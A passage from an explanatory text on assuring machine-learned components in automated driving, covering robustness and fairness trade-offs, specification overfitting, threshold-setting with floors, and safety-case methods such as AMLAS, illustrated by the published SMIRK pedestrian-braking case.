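Whether it is worth giving up some ordinary accuracy for robustness depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary detector misses 3% of pedestrians in normal clothing and 90% of those in clothing designed to fool it, while a robust detector misses 8% and 40%. If a share *q* of pedestrians wear such clothing, the robust detector misses fewer people overall only when 8 + 32*q* is less than 3 + 87*q*, so *q* must exceed about 9%. Yang and colleagues note that attackers are rare in practice and that a designer who faced a real trade-off might give up robustness altogether. That would be a reasonable decision for the emergency brake's camera, provided that another part of the car deals with the attack.

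### Robustness and new surroundings

Training a network to resist attack can make it cope less well with new streets. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that adversarial training can have this effect because it encourages reliance on spurious features. These are clues that accompany the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with it, such as the snow behind the bears in a set of photographs.

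Suppose a detector scores an image by the shape of a person, and an attacker can change the detector's clues by a total ℓ₂ size of 1. The attacker can then lower the score by 1. If the detector instead weights shape and the presence of a zebra crossing by ½ each, the attacker has to split the same total change between two clues and can lower the score by only √(¼ + ¼), or 0.71. Adversarial training therefore encourages the detector to rely on the crossing, and the detector will then be worse at finding people who cross elsewhere, as the woman in Tempe did.

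This incentive depends on the attack. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change both clues by the full amount and still lower the score by 1, so the second clue gives no protection. The second clue helps only if its values are naturally larger, because the attacker's limit is then small by comparison. Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained models on five image benchmarks and found that they relied more on backgrounds than ordinary models did. The effect was stronger after ℓ₂ training, as the theory predicts.

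More recent work shows that the result depends on the data. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that small ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on a spurious feature if its link with the label is only moderately strong. The benefit can remain when the link is very strong if the real feature is easier to learn. They confirmed this on artificial data with two features, but concede that ease of learning is difficult to measure in real images, so engineers cannot yet use the result to predict the effect on a particular detector. The effect also varies between tasks. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit for recordings of birds.

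In 2019 Dong Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training made image classifiers better at handling noise and blur but worse in fog and at low contrast. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore the fine detail that noise alters and to depend on coarse structure, which fog alters. A high score under attack is therefore no evidence that a car will be safe in fog, so the engineers should measure recall in every weather condition before and after adversarial training.

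### Robustness and fairness

In 2021 Han Xu and colleagues showed that average accuracy can also hide how unevenly adversarial training affects different classes. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, their network recognised 93% of unaltered cars and 67% of attacked ones, but only 65% of unaltered cats and 17% of attacked ones. The dataset has as many images of cats as of cars, and ordinary training produced a smaller difference. They explained the effect using two classes with unequal spread.

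Suppose a component uses a single measurement to separate vehicles from pedestrians. Vehicles average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and pedestrians average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The component classifies everything below a threshold as a vehicle. The threshold with the lowest average error is 1.93. An attacker who can change the measurement by 1 moves both classes towards the threshold, which raises the best threshold to 2.42.

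| Threshold | Vehicles wrong | Pedestrians wrong | Average | Vehicles wrong under attack | Pedestrians wrong under attack | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.93 (ordinary) | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.5% | 17.5% | 15.1% | 16.3% |
| 2.42 (robust) | 0.8% | 9.8% | 5.3% | 7.8% | 21.5% | 14.6% |

A shift of 1 is a full standard deviation for vehicles but only half of one for pedestrians, so the robust threshold lies further from the vehicles, which protects them. Average accuracy under attack improves, but pedestrians are worse off in every respect, including under attack. An engineer who looked only at the averages would see a small loss of accuracy in return for more robustness and might well accept the trade-off.

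These experiments concern classes of object, not groups of people. The same thing could happen to children within the class of pedestrians if the detector already recognises them less reliably, but the manufacturer would have to test for it. Reliance on backgrounds can add to the harm for people who appear in unusual places.

Xu and colleagues proposed giving weak classes more weight, or a wider safety margin, during training. In 2022 Xinsong Ma and colleagues found that the differences between classes grow as the training attacks become stronger, so engineers should not train against a stronger attack than they need. In 2023 Zeming Wei and colleagues adjusted the strength of the attack for each class, which improved both average and worst-class performance. A large disparity therefore results partly from how engineers train the network, and a manufacturer that reports one should have to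 show that it tried these remedies.

### Fairness at another hospital

Models corrected for fairness at one hospital often lose the benefit at another. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues reported this in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, using chest X-rays from several countries and images of skin and eyes. They trained thousands of networks, some with methods that reduce differences between groups, and compared the differences at the original hospital with those at new ones.

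The networks could infer patients' age, sex and race from the images, and those that encoded this information most strongly tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups. This suggests that the networks used group membership as a shortcut to the diagnosis. The corrections worked well on data from the original hospital, but the fairest model there was often not the fairest at other hospitals.

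Adjusting a threshold to equalise miss rates at one hospital can make them unequal at another. Suppose a network's scores for young patients with a disease are 0.1 too low because of how one hospital takes its X-rays. The developer lowers the threshold for young patients from 0.5 to 0.4, which makes their miss rate equal to that of other patients. At a second hospital, where the scores do not have this error, the lower threshold gives young patients fewer missed diagnoses than other patients but more false alarms.

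Yuzhe Yang's team found that networks chosen for encoding the least demographic information tended to be fairer at new hospitals than those chosen for the smallest difference between groups at the original hospital. This can help a developer who has no data from the buyer's hospital, but it does not guarantee fairness there. A requirement for group fairness should therefore name the sites at which it applies, and every new site needs its own test. The same holds for a car that the manufacturer tuned on European children in summer clothes and sells in a country where children wear school uniforms or thick coats.

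### The cost of making a network verifiable

Certified training reduces accuracy more than training for empirical robustness does. The certified networks described earlier correctly classified about 57% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images at the 8/255 limit, 36 points below the most robust model on the leaderboard. The loss was much smaller at 2/255, so it depends heavily on how large a change the engineers want to cover.

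Better verifiers will not necessarily recover the loss. In 2022 Nikola Jovanović and colleagues investigated why training with the crudest bounds, intervals, often gives better certified networks than training with tighter ones. They found that tighter bounds can change so abruptly with small changes in the network's parameters that the parameters are hard to optimise. The network has to be easy to train as well as easy to verify, and both requirements restrict what it can learn.

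For a camera-based detector, giving up a third of all correct answers to obtain proofs about invisible changes to the image would be indefensible. Proofs require a much smaller sacrifice in accuracy for a component with a few meaningful inputs, such as the function that decides when to brake. Engineers should therefore use proofs for the planner and the shield, and evaluate the detector through testing.

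### Specification overfitting

All these conflicts are easy to miss if a team measures only the property it is trying to improve. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo et al., 2024) calls the result specification overfitting, where a system improves on a specified metric but gets worse at its main task or at meeting the requirement behind the metric. For example, engineers might tune an emergency brake until it stops for the dummy used in the official test, but make it worse at stopping for people who move differently.

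The study examined 74 influential papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measured robustness, fairness or a particular capability. Of these, 62 tried to improve the metric, but 16 of the 62 included no analysis that could reveal overfitting, and six did not report performance on the main task. Only two of the 74 both compared several metrics and closely examined the effect on the main task. Fifty-nine gave no advice on how developers should use the metric. The sample favours highly cited papers, so it may not represent ordinary engineering practice, but it covers the work engineers take their methods from.

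Only one paper contained concrete advice. Stephen Pfohl and colleagues compared ways to make predictions of heart disease fairer, and judged them by the estimated benefit to patients. Building a fairness condition into training typically did not help. They recommended using a model whose scores are accurate probabilities for every group, and setting treatment thresholds according to the harms and benefits of treatment. The fairness metric is then used to detect a problem, and the remedy is chosen to improve patients' health.

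Legal incentives could make overfitting worse. A manufacturer that meets a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity. Roth and colleagues add that injured people may find it harder to win compensation from a company that complied. If the standard contains a poor metric, the company gains more by raising its score on that metric than by improving the product. It would be sensible to keep some metrics out of development. For instance, engineers could tune the detector on recall in rain and fog, while an independent team tests it in sleet and low sun and reports only whether it passed.

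### Floors first, then the best of the rest

Combining the results for several requirements into one score is risky, as the invented figures below show. All three detectors have the same false-alarm rate, and the minimum values come from the hazard analysis.

| Recall | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 97% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Children | 84% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
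| Heavy rain | 95% | 91% | 93% | 90% |
| Hostile clothing | 70% | 57% | 63% | 60%, if the camera works alone |
| **Average of the four** | **86.5%** | **84.0%** | **85.5%** | – |

Detector A has the best average and leads in three of the four rows, but it misses 16% of children. In the average, its advantage with hostile clothing, which few people will ever wear, offsets its worse detection of children, who are on every street. Different weights could change the ranking, but in any weighted average a large enough gain in one row can offset an unacceptable loss in another.

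In a safer procedure, the team first sets a minimum value, or floor, for each hazard, group and important condition before it sees the results. It then rejects every candidate that falls below any floor, including Detector A. Each floor needs its own test, with enough cases to show whether a candidate meets it.

The team then decides whether another component can take over some of the camera's duties. If a radar reliably detects the people the camera misses because of their clothing, the camera no longer has to meet the fourth minimum requirement. Both B and C are then acceptable, and B is better because its overall recall is higher. Without the radar, B fails that requirement and C is the only choice. The best detector therefore depends on the car's design, which the team should settle before comparing detectors.

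Moving a duty to another component works only if that component does not share the weakness. Children usually return a weaker radar echo than adults, so a radar may not make up for a camera that misses them. The National Academies caution that supplementary safeguards may not fully offset the failures of a learned component. They see more promise in mixing several models or switching between them than in making one model robust to everything. *VanillaBench* offers some support for mixing models. Among robust CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 limit, the one with the highest accuracy on unaltered images combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. A car could similarly switch to a detector trained for fog, though the switch would need its own safety requirement.

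Among the candidates that pass, the team picks the one that does best on a single measure chosen in advance, such as the expected number of serious injuries for an emergency brake. If none passes, the remaining options are to improve the detectors, restrict the ODD, redesign the system or not sell it. Lowering a floor because no candidate reached it is legitimate only if the hazard analysis was wrong.

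The strongest objection to floors is that they can increase the total number of errors. Among 9,000 adults and 1,000 children, detector A misses 140 adults and 160 children, and B misses 320 adults and 80 children, so B misses 100 more people in total. Someone who counts every missed person equally would prefer A. The case for B is that it keeps every group within the risk judged acceptable in the analysis, while A exposes children to more than that risk to give adults a better detector than they need. The team cannot settle this from the figures, because it is an ethical judgement. But since B misses more people overall, the team should try to improve A's recall for children before accepting B.

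The team should also record the minimum acceptable levels, the rejected candidates, what it gave up with each choice and who approved it. Otherwise, engineers who retrain the detector two years later may see only that B has a lower average than A and reverse the decision.

### How little the law decides

Almost no law specifies which requirement takes priority. Article 15 of the EU AI Act lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity side by side and requires an "appropriate" level of each. Roth and colleagues argue that the Act implicitly assumes that every requirement has a metric and that changing a system to satisfy one requirement will not harm its overall performance. Their second criticism goes slightly too far, because Article 9(4) requires providers to consider how the requirements interact and to achieve "an appropriate balance" in meeting them. But it doesn't rank the requirements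 or give a method for balancing them, so a provider who chose detector A and one who chose detector B could both claim to have achieved that balance.

The European Commission's non-binding 2019 ethics guidelines are more helpful. Under them, developers should state their trade-offs openly, document them, and not proceed with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. EASA comes closer to ranking the requirements, since its fairness objective applies only where bias could harm performance and safety. Britain's draft principle against a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users resembles a minimum requirement, but sets no numerical limit.

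Legislators have good reason not to rank the requirements in the same order for every product. Missing a tumour and braking for a shadow do different kinds of harm, so a ranking that suited a diagnostic system would be wrong for a car. Legislators could still require every manufacturer to publish its minimum performance levels for the groups most at risk. Parents could then find out that a car's detector misses 16% of children, and regulators could compare manufacturers without first deciding how much accuracy a given amount of robustness is worth.

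## Assembling and judging the safety case

A manufacturer that has chosen a detector and recorded its reasons must still convince people who took no part in the choice, including the conformity assessor, that the system is acceptably safe. The structured argument for this is called the safety case. It uses test reports and proofs as evidence, and the manufacturer must also show which hazard each result relates to and what assumptions the result depends on.

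### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, guides engineers through building such an argument for a learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate it with a detector for stop signs. Each of its six stages produces part of the argument:

1. **Scoping:** engineers take the component's safety requirements from the hazard analysis of the vehicle. The detector must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1%, and locate each sign to within 1.2 metres.
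2. **Requirements:** they translate these into measures that suit machine learning, and justify the translation.
3. **Data:** they write data requirements and collect separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Learning:** they train candidate models, log their choices and test the candidates internally.
5. **Verification:** the chosen model faces the verification data, which its developers have never used, and engineers add formal proofs where they can.
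6. **Deployment:** they repeat the checks on the vehicle's own computer and plan how to monitor the component in use.

Requirements can easily lose meaning in the second stage. The example replaces all three requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure combines recall, false alarms and how accurately boxes are placed. A detector with no false alarms could reach 0.90 while finding only about 90% of the signs, not the 95% originally required. Paterson and colleagues expect developers to justify the threshold, and a careful reviewer would reject this one.

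AMLAS starts from requirements that others have derived, so it cannot correct a faulty hazard analysis. A companion method, SACE, covers the whole system. As Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe its eight stages, engineers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, decide how the system will operate safely, divide the safety requirements among its parts and develop the design. They then address hazardous failures, operation outside the intended context, and verification. AMLAS is used for the machine-learned parts. A pedestrian crossing the road outside a crosswalk, the case Uber left out in Tempe, belongs in SACE's second stage. Neither method gives detailed guidance on writing good requirements for a learned component, so a team could follow both and still start from a requirement as vague as "detect pedestrians reliably".

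### A fragment of the argument

AMLAS presents the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram. A claim at the top branches into smaller claims until each one rests on a piece of evidence. Engineers attach the context in which a claim holds, and any assumption behind it, to the claim itself. For the braking system, the top claim might be that the detector meets its safety requirements throughout its ODD. Four invented claims beneath it could look like this:

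| Claim | Context | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector fails in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters | City streets, up to 60 km/h, no snow | 30,000 encounters without a failure | The encounters are independent and typical of those the cars will meet |
| It meets the same limit for children | Pedestrians under 1.4 metres tall | 30,000 encounters with children without a failure | Labellers noticed every child in the recordings |
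| The installed network behaves like the tested one | The production computer and software version | The same tests, repeated on that computer | Every car receives that version |
| The car falls back on radar in thick fog | Fog beyond the limit in the ODD | Trials in real fog | The radar finds pedestrians whom the camera cannot see |

The last column deserves the most attention. If the recordings leave out some of the pedestrians the detector missed, the first assumption is false, and the 30,000 successes are much weaker evidence than they seem. Without the diagram, that assumption might appear only in a footnote to a test report, or not at all.

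### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete one for the learned part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator. They followed AMLAS and produced all 34 documents it calls for.

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an OOD monitor called the safety cage checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The cage is mainly a second network, trained to compress and reconstruct pictures of pedestrians. This network reconstructs unfamiliar objects badly, so the cage rejects the image if the reconstruction error is large. The car brakes only if the cage accepts the image.

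The cage is meant to prevent "ghost braking", or braking for something that is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but easier to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas nobody can counteract sudden ghost braking. Their reasoning assumes that the driver is paying attention.

Borg and colleagues deliberately kept the ODD small. SMIRK drives on a rural road on a clear day, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The data came from eight human figures in the simulator's catalogue, each of which walked or ran through 616 scenarios, and from five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, in 100 more. The network was trained on two men and a woman, then verified on a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker, none of them seen in training. Engineers from a separate company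 ran the tests. Testing on new figures is much stricter than using a random split, but the 208,884 verification images still show only three people, so they provide little evidence of how SMIRK would handle others.

The first three rows below are shares of all images at the stated distance:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
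| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false positives. The cage cut them from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. Some of the false positives were harmless because the count includes badly placed boxes around real people, for whom the car should brake.

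The last row shows that the component with its cage fails the written requirement, which allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but they use a limit of 3% in their results without explaining the change.

The averages also hide how often the cage made SMIRK miss the construction worker. The cage caused 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of him. Each of the three figures appears in roughly 29,000 images at that distance, so the cage made SMIRK miss him in almost 9% of his images. That is above the 7% limit, while the average over all three figures is only 3.2%. The people in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the cage probably treated work clothes as an anomaly. The cage also never reverses a rejection, so one wrong decision can stop the car from braking for him at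 all.

The results of the whole-system tests looked better. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started too close to the car. SMIRK never braked for a simple shape, and it also passed when the team repeated the scenarios with slightly different speeds and distances. The construction worker appeared in eight of these runs, counting repeats. A system that failed to brake for him in one run in eleven would still pass all eight almost half the time.

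Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their safety case for SMIRK. The simulator contains only scripted objects, so the network encountered hardly any that might be mistaken for people. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature. They switched off the cage within ten metres because it could not reliably tell people from cylinders at that range. The case excludes deliberate attacks, and they warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what, although a real safety case needs to show who is responsible for each claim.

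Outsiders can find the changed limit and the construction worker only because the team published its tables, so a confidential safety case with the same faults might well pass.

### What a reviewer should look for

SMIRK suggests comparing every limit in the results with the limit in the requirement as a simple first check. Kroll and colleagues describe how a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, which responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after selling bonds that had lost value as rates rose.

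Other faults are harder to see because each document may be correct on its own:

| Fault | How it shows | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A proof of a property nobody needed | The property is stated in pixel levels, and no hazard refers to it | A written reason why the property prevents a hazard |
| Test data reused after retraining | The test set is older than the model, and earlier versions faced it too | A log of every test, and results on new data |
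| An ODD drawn to fit the data | Its limits match the recordings, for example by excluding rain because nobody filmed in rain | Records of where and when customers drive |
| An average that hides a group | The case gives one miss rate for all pedestrians | Numbers of cases and misses for each group, with the monitor running |
| A monitor never tested on real shift | The tests use only artificial noise or simple objects | Recordings of real fog, dirt and unfamiliar clothing, with a count of wrong rejections |
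| Compliance documents in place of evidence | A claim about the product rests on a certificate, a policy or a training record | A measurement of the product itself |

AMLAS guards against the first fault by requiring engineers to justify that a proved property represents the intent of the safety requirement. In the stop-sign example, a tool verifies the network against simulated fog up to a strength of 0.5 on the tool's own scale. This supports the safety case only if fog on real roads is equivalent to less than 0.5 on that scale, which engineers have to establish by comparing the simulation with photographs of measured fog.

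SMIRK's team took its list of possible pedestrians from the simulator's catalogue, which includes boys but no girls, and only male road workers. This is reasonable in a simulator, because no other pedestrians can appear there. A car maker that took its list from its own recordings would exclude people who will certainly cross the road.

In the stop-sign example, the developers trained everyone who drew boxes, then checked a random sample of the boxes. Only the check shows whether the boxes are right, although the training record can also look like evidence about data quality. SMIRK's written arguments have a related weakness because they are mostly lists of documents. The diagrams contain the claims, but a reader has to work out why the listed documents are enough to support them.

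Sound evidence can also come from a different system than the one being assessed. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem for the 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A manufacturer that moves a detector from a van to a low sports car should likewise expect to be asked whether its old test results still apply.

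### How to express confidence

A reviewer who finds none of these faults still has to decide how far to trust the case, and specialists disagree about how to express that trust.

A reviewer could give every claim a probability and combine the probabilities. Suppose the reviewer is 99% sure that each of 34 documents is right, and the doubts are independent. The probability that all 34 are right is then 71%. If the manufacturer left out half of them, the same calculation would give 84%, so a case with less evidence would look stronger.

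Probabilities are still useful for showing which doubts matter. Suppose the reviewer is 95% sure that the test encounters were typical, and that the detector fails in 1 in 10,000 encounters if they were and 1 in 100 if they were not. The expected failure rate is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,700. Most of that comes from the possibility that the test encounters were not typical, and testing another 30,000 encounters of the same kind would not reduce that doubt.

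Another option is to rely on the argument. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) treats a safety case as an approximation to a logical proof, in which the top claim must follow if the supporting claims are true. A reviewer first checks the reasoning for gaps, and only then uses subjective probabilities to express how strongly the evidence supports the case. This prevents an author from using a high score to make up for a missing step. But arguments about real streets always contain steps that are only probable, and the author has to turn those into explicit assumptions.

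The third approach is to try to defeat the argument. A defeater is a specific doubt, such as "the recordings leave out pedestrians whom both the driver and the radar missed". *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to report how many of the defeaters raised the team has resolved. A result of 8 out of 10 does not mean an 80% probability of safety. The ratio is also easy to manipulate, since an author who adds ten trivial doubts and resolves them all can report 18 out of 20.

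*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns the most capable general-purpose AI systems, is stricter than *Assurance 2.0* about defeaters, which are doubts about the argument. Until the team settles a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the claim that the system is safe. The team must either refute the doubt with evidence or accept it and change the argument or the system. *Assurance 2.0* allows users to complete a case with some doubts unresolved if they explicitly accept them.

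Bloomfield and Rushby have since argued that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement, as *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports. This is the most sensible position for the braking system. Engineers can give a statistical confidence level for the failure rate, because they measured it. They should describe the doubts about their assumptions in words and name whoever accepted each remaining doubt. An assessor told only that the case deserves "92% confidence" would not know what to investigate next.

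### Lessons from past disasters

Kroll and colleagues, in a paper on what AI developers can learn from disasters, warn that all formal verification "requires strong assumptions". Some are so basic that nobody thinks to write them down. On the Space Shuttle mission STS-124, a crack in a sensor circuit turned a diode into a capacitor, and the control modules then read the same sensors differently. A proof that the modules would agree when given identical readings would have been correct, but it would not have helped because their readings differed. A safety case that includes such a proof also needs a claim about the wiring, supported by its own evidence.

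Kroll and colleagues also find that people often knew about the hazard before the disaster. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly against launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor prevailed. In safety-case terms, the engineers had raised a defeater, and the managers launched without resolving it. Recording doubts therefore helps only if an unresolved doubt can stop the launch.

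Appointing someone to attack the safety case may achieve little. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had limited effect when the others regarded the dissent as a formality. A critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. This advice is sound, although the evidence for it comes partly from studying failures. Warnings look clearer after an accident, and accident reports omit the many ignored warnings that no accident followed.

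### Safety cases for newer AI systems

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why traditional safety cases do not suit generative AI and AI agents. Developers discover what such a system can do only after training it. Often no correct answer exists to test against, so developers argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. The company using the system may also depend on a model that a supplier can change without notice.

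Lee and colleagues sort claims, arguments and evidence into types and offer reusable templates for recurring problems. One template covers comparison with an existing system, and another covers updates. For updates, they want the safety case linked to live measurements, so that a change in the model triggers a review of the claims that depend on it. Their example is a system that evaluates government tenders, which is very different from an emergency brake. Of the three difficulties, a car maker is most likely to share the last. If it buys its detector from a supplier, its contract should forbid changes to the network without new evidence.

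Templates are also risky because engineers can fill them in without thinking. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that reusing an argument where it does not belong can be dangerous.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Kroll and colleagues call it an open empirical question whether documents about datasets and models reduce risk, and warn that preparing them can become an expensive ritual. The historical evidence on whether safety cases reduce risk is suggestive but hard to interpret.

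Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms in 1992, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. Serious leaks became much less common over the next two decades. But Britain also gave the industry a new regulator and new fire rules in the same period, so nobody can credit the improvement to safety cases alone. The same problem affects SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for assuring the integrity of submarine hulls. By Kroll and colleagues' account, only one submarine it covered has been lost in an accident, the Scorpion, after the Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul. The programme controls physical work as well as documents, so its record is weak evidence for the effect of documents alone.

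There is clearer evidence that a bad safety case can fail to prevent an accident. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. The people who prepared the Nimrod's had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left more than 40% of the hazards open.

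A better test would compare products whose makers had to write a safety case with similar products whose makers did not. This is difficult because regulators usually impose the requirement on a whole industry at once and serious accidents are rare. Researchers could more easily plant known faults in safety cases, such as SMIRK's changed limit, and count the faults that reviewers find.
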